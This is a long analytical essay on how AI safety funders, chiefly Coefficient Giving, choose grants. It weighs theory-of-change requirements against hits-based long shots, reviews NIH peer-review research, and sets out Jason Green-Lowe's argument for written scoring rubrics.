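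The dagger is also a little awkward because Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing safety technique would keep working on AI systems much more capable than people, and it thought the remaining obstacles called for fundamental research. Moonshots were the only area set aside for entirely new approaches to making safety techniques work on such systems. Theoretical researchers could apply in other areas, one of them starred, so the dagger doesn't settle the later dispute over whether the funder neglects theory.

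### A funder that accepts vaguer cases

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller grantmaker whose team has also made grants as the Long-Term Future Fund, tells applicants more openly that they can get funding despite a weak theory of impact. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund is most excited about people and projects with a clear theory of change, but it will also support projects it thinks are good enough "even if the case for impact is more vague" or the route to impact is less direct.

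The fund lists hits-based giving as a separate entry among its criteria. Its example is a niche policy proposal that governments may completely ignore, but that might influence one of them enormously. In the same list, the fund favors both clear causal accounts and bets that will probably fail, but it requires neither.

The fund also values what it might learn from a grant. Its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos about AI safety, when other funders doubted that public communication outside papers and long blog posts was worth supporting. The team made the grant partly to find out whether videos could have an impact. The videos reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and the fund counts the grant among its better ones. Requiring a detailed theory at the outset would be premature in a case like this, because the funder uses the grant to test the theory.

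A grantmaker at the fund scores each application from −5 to +5, colleagues add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A vague theory of change lowers the score, but other strengths can make up for it. Coefficient Giving also judges applications as a whole, so in practice the two funders may treat the same vague proposal similarly. The difference in wording could still affect who applies. Someone who has a strong hunch but can't clearly explain where it leads might see theory of change listed first among Coefficient Giving's six criteria and decide not to apply.

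### Designing the project first

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on 25 January 2026. It was pleased with the resulting grants and expected to give more to AI governance that year, but it wanted staff to spend more of their time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps" and less on this call. It said it would probably open other governance calls but didn't say when.

Those staff moved to active grantmaking, in which the funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and looks for someone to run it. Suppose there is no trusted scorecard comparing AI companies' safety practices. Staff find out whether anyone already produces a scorecard and, if so, why it falls short. They sketch an organisation that could do better, including roughly what it would publish and whom it would need to hire. Then they approach people who might lead it. Once someone agrees, staff help that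 person turn the sketch into a proposal and a budget, then investigate the grant and recommend it.

Some of the people who do this work are quite junior. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship with the funder's technical team, run through the training programme that Berger cites as a hit. Fellows may plan new projects, including new organisations. They interview outside experts, assess how important, neglected and tractable a project is, and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. They may also draft sections of future calls for proposals, so the team evidently still intends to invite public applications. Mentors supervise the fellows, but a fellow may still write the first version of a theory of impact that someone else will spend years carrying out.

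With active grantmaking, a reviewer doesn't have to work out from a page of text whether a stranger is confused or ahead of everyone else, as in the public calls, because the reasoning began with the reviewer's own team. But the person who investigates the grant has also helped to invent the project. After months of work on an idea and a long search for someone to lead it, a grantmaker will find it hard to notice that the idea was wrong. Since a typical grant now needs only one other person's approval, a lot depends on how hard that person questions the project.

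Prospective founders provide another check on a plan, because staff have to persuade them to leave their jobs, and the best candidates have good ones. If several capable people decline because they don't believe the plan would work, staff gain evidence against it that they would not get from applications.

### Why the funder stopped waiting

One of the funder's reasons is that nobody was sending it good applications for some of the work it thought most important. A public call attracts proposals for work that people already want to do and know how to do. For example, the funder observes that most people who work on catastrophic AI risk lack the experience to protect AI systems from spies and saboteurs. Many security engineers who have that experience have presumably never thought about catastrophic risk, so neither group is likely to propose such work.

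Another reason is that time may be short. Coefficient Giving wrote in its September 2026 update that many experts now expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect the same, for reasons including rapid progress in AI, software agents that write code, and the leading companies' revenue growth. New organisations take time to hire and plan. If one needs two years to become useful and the danger may arrive in three, a funder who waits a year for the right applicant leaves no time for any other delay.

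The funder also expects a wave of new philanthropic money, though it isn't sure how much or when. It wants organisations in place that can spend the money well when it comes.

These are good reasons to act without waiting for applicants, but much weaker reasons to believe that staff have identified the right gaps. Short timelines make such mistakes worse, since a field that has built the wrong organisation has less time to build another. If transformative AI is twenty years away, a funder has time to wait for someone to propose a better idea than its own. Coefficient Giving partly allows for both possibilities. One team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, plans specifically for the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across longer and shorter timelines.

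Designing an organisation and finding a founder also takes far more staff time than assessing a proposal that somebody else has written, and the funder calls staff time the main limit on its impact. So the funder chose the more laborious method when it was already short of staff, and it partly made up for the extra work by closing a route through which ideas its staff hadn't thought of could reach it.

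### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind with the September update, reopening that route in a different form. *About Project Tailwind* describes it as a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, who would take on basic problems "that no one owns". The document compares AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. AI had nothing similar until recently.

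Anyone can fill in the form, but Coefficient Giving writes in *We want the world's top talent at the helm* that it expects many of its most promising leads to come from other sources. It employs talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, approaches people directly and holds pitch days with other organisations. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, whereas it planned to answer every expression of interest under the governance call. It automatically discards submissions that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI, or that its software identifies as AI-written.

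According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Tailwind founders will still need "a compelling theory of change", in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions and where success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen. The funder publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, but founders may bring better ideas, and it expects the very best founders to have strong opinions of their own. How much of the theory of impact a founder must supply therefore depends on where the idea comes from. A founder who picks an item from the list adopts the funder's account of why the problem matters and works out how to solve it. A founder with a different idea has to supply both, much as the moonshot applicants of 2025 did.

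The money comes in stages:

- $200,000 to $2 million, usually for 9 to 18 months, to develop an idea and build a team
- $2 million to $20 million, for 18 to 36 months, to launch and grow
- $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record

Founders can ask for the next stage as soon as things go well, even after three months.

Funding long shots in stages is much cheaper. Suppose ten teams get $1 million each, and the one that proves worth expanding gets another $20 million. The total is $30 million, whereas giving all ten teams $20 million at the start would cost $200 million for the same success. The saving depends on early results showing which team is the good one, but the funder warns founders that they will have little feedback.

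For the largest grants, Coefficient Giving expects "a meaningful likelihood of success". This is compatible with its earlier willingness to fund projects that would probably fail, if a chance of about 10% counts as meaningful. But a project with a 1% chance presumably belongs in the cheap early round, however much it might achieve.

The funder doesn't always start small, though. In the September update, it wrote that it wants to bet big from the start where its conviction is high. Its $160 million for Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is four times what it planned to spend on the entire technical call. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In the governance call, by contrast, it advised new organisations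 to begin with something narrow and grow once that had worked.

### The warning of 2016

In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy warned against backing unremarkable people to carry out plans that appeal to the funder. The page that replaced the essay in 2025 doesn't include this warning. In it, Coefficient Giving describes a more active role, sometimes encouraging grantees to be more ambitious and offering them more money than they asked for.

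Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator*, a programme for people who don't have a plan yet, comes closest to what the essay warned against. It offers individuals and small teams a salary for six months to two years while they research a problem and prepare a pitch, ideally for a project that could grow to $10 million or more. The first group will work on AI security, and the funder has named the problems it wants them to take on, such as protecting AI models from theft. A place doesn't guarantee a grant afterwards. But the stated goal is to help participants develop plans "that we feel excited to scale up", and these are hard to tell apart from plans that appeal to the funder.

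Coefficient Giving could reply that the warning was about unremarkable people, and that it is working hard to find remarkable ones. That reply is partly fair, because a Fields medallist would not simply carry out someone else's plan, and the Navigators get up to two years to develop their own approach to the problem.

The essay's reason for the warning was that the people with the deepest understanding should make the decisions. Active grantmaking fits that principle better than it may seem to. A grantmaker who reads hundreds of proposals and talks to most of the organisations in a field may well know better than any applicant what nobody is doing, though the founder will know better how to do it, at least after a few months in the job. So it makes sense for the funder to choose the problem and the founder to choose the method. The warning applies most strongly when the funder chooses both,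 as may happen when staff have planned an organisation in detail before they meet the person who will run it.

Coefficient Giving expects the very best founders to have strong opinions about what to do. If so, people who accept a plan that someone else has drafted are less likely to be among them. Some will accept because they think the plan is right, and others because it comes with several million dollars. The funder will find it hard to tell them apart, since both will sound convinced.

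Plans drawn up by one funder are also likely to share that funder's mistakes. Ten organisations founded to fill ten gaps in the same strategy could all turn out to be useless for the same reason. Public applicants bring their own theories, and even if staff filter out the ones they find implausible, some of the rest may be right where the funder is wrong.

A funder that lets a founder change plans after the grant is still backing a leader in roughly the sense Karnofsky meant, while one that insists on the original plan has in effect hired a contractor. For example, a founder may propose a scorecard because nobody is producing one, then discover in the first year that nobody would use it and want to spend the money on something else.

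## What requiring a causal account does to long shots

A funder who asks an applicant to justify a project may want evidence that it works, a high chance of success, an explanation of how it could work, or measurable outputs. Karnofsky's 2016 essay rules out only the demands for strong evidence and for a high chance of success. People often treat all four as a single demand for rigour, which makes hits-based giving look like a refusal to ask for any of them.

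| Demand | Question for the activation-monitoring team | Position in the 2016 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Has a probe like this already caught real sabotage? | Not required |
| High chance of success | Will the probe probably prevent harm? | Not required |
| Explanation | How could a probe make a catastrophe less likely? | Staff must explain much of their thinking, but never all of it |
| Measurable outputs | What will the team have in a year that a grantmaker can check? | No rule either way |

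At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky asked staff to explain the arguments that seemed most important or most doubtful, and he planned to question them less as he came to trust them. Applicants who answer a public call and don't know the funder have to explain their arguments in writing.

One grant from the funder's science programme met some of these demands and failed others. In 2017 the funder gave Arizona State University $6.4 million to test a vaccine meant to prevent many kinds of cancer. Youngs (2017), in *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*, called the project high-risk because the idea was new and because trials of preventive vaccines against non-infectious diseases are rare and hard to run. The evidence was thin and the odds were poor, but the causal explanation is short. Tumours make abnormal protein fragments, and a vaccine might train the immune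 system to attack cells that carry them while a cancer is still at an early stage. The result is also easy to measure, because the researchers give some of 800 healthy pet dogs the vaccine and the rest a placebo, then count the tumours over five years.

The reverse also happens. A training programme may turn out good researchers for years without anyone knowing which part of it works.

Some other funders of risky research ask for an explanation without asking for evidence. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a Transformative Research Award for unconventional projects. According to the award notice, as reproduced on the grant-listing website Granted AI, applicants don't need preliminary data but must show the potential for a major impact "based on the strength of the logic".

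DARPA, the American military's research agency, judges proposals using eight questions written by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* introduces them as a way to decide how much risk is worth taking. They cover what the researchers are trying to do, stated without jargon, how people do it today, what is new in the approach and why it should succeed, who cares, and what difference success would make. The rest cover risks, cost, time, and the "mid-term and final 'exams'" that would show whether the project had worked.

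None of the eight questions sets a minimum chance of success or requires existing evidence. A researcher with a 2% chance of success could answer nearly all of them honestly, though "why do you think it will be successful?" would be awkward. The final exam for success is harder to apply to AI safety. The activation-monitoring team could take a mid-term exam, such as catching flaws planted in code, but nobody can test whether the team has prevented a catastrophe.

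So a funder can demand a causal account and still back long shots. The trouble starts with projects that nobody can yet explain.

### A clear path against a long shot

Suppose project A needs four things to go right, each with a 70% chance, and does 100 units of good if they all do. Its chance of success is 0.7^4, or 24%, so its expected value is 24 units. Project B has no clear path to impact, but somebody with good judgement gives it a 2% chance of doing 2,000 units of good, for an expected value of 40. A funder who insists on a clear path will choose A and give up 16 units of expected value.

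That comparison assumes the funder knows B is a real long shot. In practice, the funder has many applications that look like B. Some are real long shots that others have overlooked, and the rest are confused projects with no chance. If one in ten is real, an application picked at random is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 units, a sixth of A's value.

To do as well as A, the funder needs 60% of the B-like projects it funds to be real, since 0.6 × 40 = 24. This takes very good judgement. Out of 100 such applications, ten are real and 90 are confused. A grantmaker who recognises nine of the real ones can approve at most six of the confused ones and still reach 60%. One who is right about each kind 80% of the time will approve eight real projects and 18 confused ones, so only 31% of the grants will go to real projects. The grants will then be worth about 12 units each on average, half as much as A.

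Requiring a causal account is another way to sort applicants. Suppose that half of the people with real projects can produce a decent account when pressed, and so can one in ten of the confused people. Five real projects and nine confused ones get through, worth about 14 units each on average. That is more than three times the value of a random pick, but the funder has rejected half of the potential hits.

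Whether the loss matters depends on what is scarce. If the funder has money for 14 grants, it gets 200 units from the sorted pile and 56 from a random selection. If it has enough money, funding all 100 would return 400 units, but the extra 86 grants would return about 2.3 units each, a tenth of what A returns.

Requiring a causal account is useless if applicants with confused ideas can write one just as well as other applicants, which is more likely now that AI systems can write a fluent account for anybody. The requirement does harm if the projects with real promise are the hardest to explain.

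The argument for requiring a causal account depends mostly on the share of odd-looking projects that are good, which nobody knows for AI safety. If half of them are good, a random pick is worth 20 units and A has almost no advantage.

### Two ways to get the path wrong

Project A's estimate of 24 units is also unreliable. If the true chance of each step is 50%, the chance that all four succeed is 6%, and A is worth about 6 units. In that case, overestimating each step by 20 percentage points made the applicant's total nearly four times too high.

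The opposite mistake is to write down one route and forget the others. If a project could reach the same goal by three independent routes, each with a 24% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.76^3, or 56%. For example, the activation-monitoring team's probe might fail, but the examples of sabotage it collected might help a company test a better monitor. Or one of the researchers might join a company's security team three years later and do something there that nobody had planned. Applicants rarely include these other routes in a proposal because they would look like excuses for failing.

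A common objection to AI safety projects is that some technical or political success won't matter unless something harder also happens. The objection is right if every route to impact depends on the harder thing, but often only the route the objector has in mind does.

Extra routes to impact help less when they share a step. If all three need an AI company to act on the research, and there is only a 10% chance that any company will, the chance that at least one route succeeds can't be more than 10%.

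Project A could therefore be worth 6 units or 56, depending on which mistake the applicant made, and B's 40 falls within that range. The answer also depends on how many steps the applicant lists. Dividing the same plan into eight steps and giving each one 70% produces 6%, so a reviewer who multiplies the probabilities will penalize applicants for being thorough. The list of steps is still useful because it gives a reviewer particular claims to question, but it is much less useful for calculating a score.

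### One model or several

Karnofsky had reached a similar view of long causal chains by June 2014, two months before the Open Philanthropy Project got its name. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he distinguished two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, makes a best guess about each part, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions together. The cluster thinker gives limited weight to an uncertain perspective, however large the benefits it implies.

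He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research slightly improves the odds that people will one day settle in space. His sequence thinker estimates the value of space settlement, then reduces it to account for uncertainty, weak management, experts' doubts and the poor record of such charities. These reductions cut the estimate to 1/8,000 of its original value, but the space charity still wins because the original was so large. His cluster thinker counts the same calculation as one point in the space charity's favour but chooses the vaccine charity.

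Karnofsky thought that cluster thinking led to better decisions, mainly because a single mistake can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. His example was an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. The argument had ten premises, each of which Hanson gave a probability of 50% to 80%. If one premise deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out an unlikely condition, the conclusion would be wildly wrong. Karnofsky believed that such errors usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. He paid less attention to overlooked ways a plan could succeed, though he noted that some of an action's most likely benefits may be ones nobody has thought of.

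But he also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions, leads to deeper understanding and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would rule out. When investigating a charity, GiveWell worked hard on its causal chain, then accepted "some missing links" when making its recommendation.

Grantmakers could sensibly ask each applicant to write a theory of impact and use it to find the weak points. A gap in the theory would count against the project but wouldn't by itself be enough to reject it.

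However, cluster thinking disfavors project B. It limits the weight given to any uncertain argument, so a shaky 2% chance of 2,000 units counts for little more than a shaky 2% chance of 200. Karnofsky also wanted arguments with stranger implications to have stronger support, but two years later he wrote that a funder looking for hits must be ready to back strange ideas that have little evidence behind them.

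Part of the answer is in the 2014 post. He made an exception for new ideas, which he thought were usually flawed but often contained something important. Promoting such an idea so that others can test and improve it may be worthwhile, even though quietly acting on it may do more harm than good. He also gave more weight to a chain of reasoning if someone had studied every link. He admitted that he had at first dismissed other effective altruists' views on the worst global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found they had more research behind them than he had thought. A funder who applied his rule mechanically might have stayed out of AI safety.

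The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make a more basic objection to causal plans in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards a very ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so people who only take steps that seem to lead there will miss the ones that do. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but their inventors weren't trying to build a computer. In Stanley and Lehman's own experiments, programs had to steer a simulated robot through a maze full of misleading dead ends. Programs that searched for any new behaviour reached the exit more reliably than programs that searched for behaviour that brought the robot closer to it.

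If this argument is right, even an honest and careful causal account will leave out the most valuable work. But a program can try thousands of new behaviours at almost no cost, while a grantmaker pays for every attempt. Most interesting research also leads somewhere other than AI safety. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years can't wait for a discovery like the vacuum tube to become useful, so the argument is better suited to a government with a large science budget and decades to spend.

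### What reviewers do with unusual proposals

Studies of science funding offer some evidence on this, though none of the main ones compares applicants who had to supply a causal account with applicants who didn't. Most of them concern the other demands, for evidence and for a high chance of success. Stephan and Franzoni (2023), for instance, report that some scientists blame NIH's caution on its emphasis on feasibility, which applicants are expected to demonstrate with preliminary findings. This requirement combines the two demands, and hits-based giving makes neither.

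The best-known comparison is between funding people and funding projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists on NIH grants. The institute, an American charity, backs individual biomedical scientists for years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants pay for a defined project and come up for review sooner. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but they also produced more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

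The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment. The institute chooses exceptional people, and its selectors may see promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. Its investigators also get more time, freedom and patience, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from not having to follow a plan. A funder learns nothing from the comparison about an unknown applicant with a strange idea, because the institute doesn't fund such people.

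Later work on NIH itself supports this. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways: whether the work had extreme results, disrupted its field, departed from the investigator's earlier work, or stood out from other work in the field. By all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

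These scientists had already won a grant and taken their risks. Azoulay (2023) suggested using NIH's application records to check whether reviewers also penalise risk when scientists first apply. The renewal stage matters for Coefficient Giving regardless, since its grantmakers rely more on past results when they renew a grant. A funder can say it accepts failure in its calls for proposals and still teach grantees to avoid it, if those whose risky projects failed don't get a second grant.

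The most careful evidence on first applications comes from a grant competition at an American medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 researchers, gave each 15 of the 150 proposals at random, and asked for scores out of ten. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. The team measured each proposal's novelty as the fraction of possible pairs among its standard medical keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature.

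The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and the way the proposal was written. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own specialism, with a gap of roughly one point between the most distant proposals and the closest. Because the team assigned proposals at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself lowers scores, presumably because experts notice more faults. Open Philanthropy's technical call favoured research areas that its evaluators knew well. If AI safety reviewers behave like medical ones, applicants in those areas would face harsher reviews. A specialist in probes, for example, would score the activation-monitoring team lower than a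 generalist would.

The result on novelty is weaker. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to proposals, and without the statistical adjustments the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and his co-authors also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. The reviewers may have marked down projects like B in the example above because most such projects are confused.

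Other experiments suggest how the penalty might arise. In *Peer review* (2022), scientists scored proposals using mock comments from a lead reviewer, and the risks in those comments affected their scores more than the strengths did. When a call asks applicants to name their own risks, as the AI governance call did, an honest answer gives the reviewer reasons to mark the proposal down, unless the reviewer deliberately gives credit for honesty.

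Averaging reviewers' scores may make things worse. If three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 and another 10, 9 and 2, both average 7, but only the second has won real enthusiasm. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas seldom get consistently high ratings, so agencies that fund the highest averages tend to pass them over. In the paper's large survey, biomedical researchers choosing between hypothetical proposals tended to prefer the ones that divided reviewers. Coefficient Giving largely avoids this problem, since an enthusiastic grantmaker needs to convince only one other person.

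### Can reviewers recognise a hit?

The worked example relied heavily on judgement, so it matters whether reviewers' scores predict results. In 2015 two economists published a study of more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants. Each ten-point drop in a grant's score went with 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents, according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*. The link held after the economists allowed for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding famous names. It was strongest for the most highly cited papers, which is evidence against the view that panels can't recognise a hit.

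Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data for only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles. NIH funds so few applications that its hard choices mostly fall within this group, where the scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive. *Research Funding*, an article from the same year, described the scores' predictive power within this group as "scarcely superior" to chance. It used the result to argue for a modified lottery, in which reviewers screen out the weak applications and a draw picks the winners from the rest.

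Both findings can be true because results vary so much between grants. The median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, while the average was 291, because a small number of grants did far better than the others. A difference of about 15% in citations for every ten points of score is therefore clear across 130,000 grants but almost no help in choosing between two of them.

Neither analysis can show how many hits NIH rejected, which is what a hits-based funder would most like to know, because both cover only grants that NIH funded. A small clue comes from the roughly 1% of grants with scores so poor that they would normally have failed. NIH officials had apparently made exceptions for these grants, and on average they did better than expected from their scores. The group is tiny and unusual, but it resembles hits-based giving more than anything else in the data does, because a member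 of staff overruled the panel to back each project.

### The applications that NIH turned down

In October 2016, Open Philanthropy invited all unsuccessful applicants for that year's NIH Transformative Research Award to send it the same proposals, along with any NIH reviews. Within three weeks it had 120 applications, more than half of all those that NIH had received. According to Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, a small team read all 120 abstracts and kept 73 proposals, then spent three or four hours on each written evaluation. After outside reviews and rough calculations of impact, Open Philanthropy funded four projects for a total of $10.8 million, more than half of which went to the cancer vaccine trial in dogs.

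The team found very little correlation between its own judgements and NIH's. Of the proposals that survived its first cut, 44% had also passed NIH's first stage, and the share was similar among those it had dropped. The team then rated the abstracts of the 12 projects that had won NIH awards, without knowing which proposals they were competing against. The abstracts averaged 3.6 out of 5 and all would have survived the first cut, although a quarter of them got a "low" rating from at least one person.

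This doesn't show that either set of reviewers was right. Open Philanthropy was looking for the largest humanitarian benefit and NIH for science that might overturn accepted ideas, so some disagreement was natural. Leaving out the 12 winners also removed the proposals the two were most likely to agree on. Youngs was confident that Open Philanthropy had left some deserving projects unfunded, but its staff couldn't agree on which ones.

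More surprisingly, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought many of the proposals were only about as novel as those in an ordinary call, even though they had come from a programme meant to attract risky and unconventional research. Staff guessed that applicants had held back because they expected a review panel.

If that guess is right, much of the harm from a demanding application process is not visible in the rejections. Scientists drop their strange ideas before they apply and submit safer ones, even to a second funder who tolerates more risk. But other explanations are possible. Most scientists may have fairly conventional ideas, or those with truly strange ideas may not apply to NIH at all.

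### How much of this applies to AI safety

Applicants' habit of guessing what reviewers want probably carries over best to AI safety, where it may even be stronger. A biologist whom NIH rejects can try other large funders, but Coefficient Giving is so much bigger than most philanthropic funders of AI safety that anyone planning a career in the field has good reason to learn what it likes. Its published lists of research areas and desired projects make this easier, but a researcher who reads them may never write up an idea they don't include.

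The results on renewals and on funding people carry over less well. The medical studies count papers, citations and patents, and a highly cited paper on AI safety may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A medical scientist with ten years of freedom can fail several times and still succeed, whereas a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years may have time for only one failure. That strengthens the case for asking early how a project could matter in time, but not for asking for proof, which would take even longer to collect.

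These studies also don't directly show what rule funders should adopt about causal accounts, because NIH's ordinary grants impose many requirements at once. A funder could test this requirement separately. Azoulay has proposed randomised experiments on NIH's review process, and Coefficient Giving could run a simpler one by leaving the theory-of-change question off a random half of the application forms in its next public call. If the shorter form brought in more ideas that staff had never considered but thought worth discussing, the question has been keeping such ideas out, whereas if it brought in only more confused applications, the question is a useful filter.

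## Trusted judgement or written scoring criteria

Coefficient Giving relies mostly on the judgement of the grantmaker who investigates a project to decide how much weight to give the applicant's explanation. Many government agencies and some foundations instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria with a number of points for each. Jason Green-Lowe, whose organisation closed after several funders turned it down, has argued that AI safety funders should use rubrics too.

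### From two signatures to one

In 2016 every Open Philanthropy grant needed approval from both Tuna and Karnofsky, but the organisation hoped that they would scrutinise grants less over time. Senior staff would question a new programme officer closely at first, then less as they came to trust the officer's answers. Toner said that they would eventually spot-check a claim or two. Sometimes another colleague was assigned to argue against a grant, but the grant could go ahead without that colleague's approval.

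By 2017 the funder had a rule for this, which it called 50/40/10. Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to understand and be excited about at least half of a programme officer's grants, and in effect they used those grants as evidence about the rest. For another 40%, it was enough that they could imagine being convinced if they knew more. The last 10% was discretionary.

Karnofsky had considered the alternative of having reviewers score each proposal on fixed criteria and combining the scores with a formula. He thought it excellent for funders who, like many governments, want to avoid looking unfair or backing poor work, but much less appealing for a funder looking for hits. Applicants learn to write for the criteria, and once some do, the others may have to. The criteria can't accommodate a project better than anything their designers imagined. And the more opinions the formula combines, the less room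 it leaves for one person's unusual judgement. He allowed an exception for a process that people with deep knowledge of a field had designed very carefully to find hits.

He was almost as frank about the weaknesses of trust. He found people very hard to evaluate, and the only good method he knew was to work with them for a long time. Trusted people might also favour their friends.

By 2026 Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly good enough to fund. A typical grant needs one approver besides the investigator, and the $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days. New staff also get a lot of responsibility quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of the AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first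 year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

Karnofsky's programme officers were supposed to earn that kind of freedom over years of questioning. Someone senior presumably still approves a newcomer's grants, but at this pace that person can't question each grant the way Karnofsky and Tuna did. The funder still trusts its programme officers but has cut back on the process meant to justify that trust. That may be the right choice if the danger is only a few years away, but it makes Green-Lowe's complaint harder to dismiss than it would have been in 2016.

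### The complaint from the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a small organisation in Washington that lobbied Congress for strict laws on advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures all declined to fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it, but not with enough money to keep it open, and it stopped operating in 2025. Green-Lowe, its executive director, made his case in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The first was partly an appeal for money, so he was not a neutral observer.

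Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to referee grants for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, using written scoring criteria. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them increase their income. For qualities that couldn't be counted, independent judges compared the programme with a detailed description of what the funder wanted. The organisers averaged the judges' scores and published the ranking. Federal law required this process, but Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations found it normal.

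He contrasts it with the final email he got from Open Philanthropy. The funder praised the centre's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and thought its lobbying record better than it had first believed but still not strong enough. It concluded that the centre's counterfactual impact, the difference a grant would make compared with no grant, didn't clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations. (Donors get no tax deduction for gifts to such organisations in the United States, so money for them is scarce.)

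Green-Lowe wanted to know what standard the centre had been expected to meet. He found no scores or benchmarks in the email. He thought it touched on at most three of the funder's six published criteria, with nothing about strategic judgement, risk or scale. He still didn't know how many bills the centre should have changed for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have told the donors he couldn't do it on that budget and saved them the money.

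The other funders told him even less. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, and a grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, has also complained, though more politely, about the depth of Open Philanthropy's grant reviews.

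A rejection email is a poor guide to how a funder reached its decision. Open Philanthropy's staff had used an internal template with questions and forecasts since 2017, so its files may well contain a fuller assessment of the centre. The email shows that the applicant learned very little from months of discussion. That is a failing, but it doesn't mean Open Philanthropy had no reasons for its decision.

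Green-Lowe sent a draft of his criticism to all five funders a week before he published it. Several corrected mistakes, but by his account none produced a formal scoring system. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria". This claim is plainly too strong, since Green-Lowe had spent five years administering such criteria, but it confirms his account of that fund.

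### Who judges, and what they can learn

Green-Lowe blames the informality partly on the funders' staff. He looked up the AI safety grantmakers at the five organisations and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation, though a few had held other jobs at mainstream charities. He thinks effective altruists are better than most foundations at choosing causes and worse at choosing grants within them, because they invented their own methods and had nothing to test them against.

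Green-Lowe argued that a funder of malaria programmes can see which grants reduced malaria, and so which grantmakers and methods worked. In AI governance, he argued, a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and by then it's too late to choose better grants. He later conceded in a comment that he had put this too loosely. Progress can be measured, he wrote, but somebody has to decide what to measure and make a deliberate effort to do so. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, press mentions, public endorsements in congressional press releases and edits to bills.

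The centre's own record shows the limits of such counts. A former colleague of his reported more than 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three cases in which an office accepted edits that made a draft bill meaningfully safer. If the centre's work cost about $2 million, that is about $5,000 a meeting and nearly $700,000 for each bill edited. A lobbyist could say whether those prices are normal, but nobody could say how the work compares with a year of research on activation monitoring. The colleague said they didn't really know whether the centre had made an impact.

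Green-Lowe also argues that the staff's backgrounds bias them towards research. From websites and LinkedIn profiles, he estimated that 202.5 full-time equivalents worked on research into AI governance in the United States and 55.75 on advocacy, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. Among the grantmakers, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience, which is almost the same ratio.

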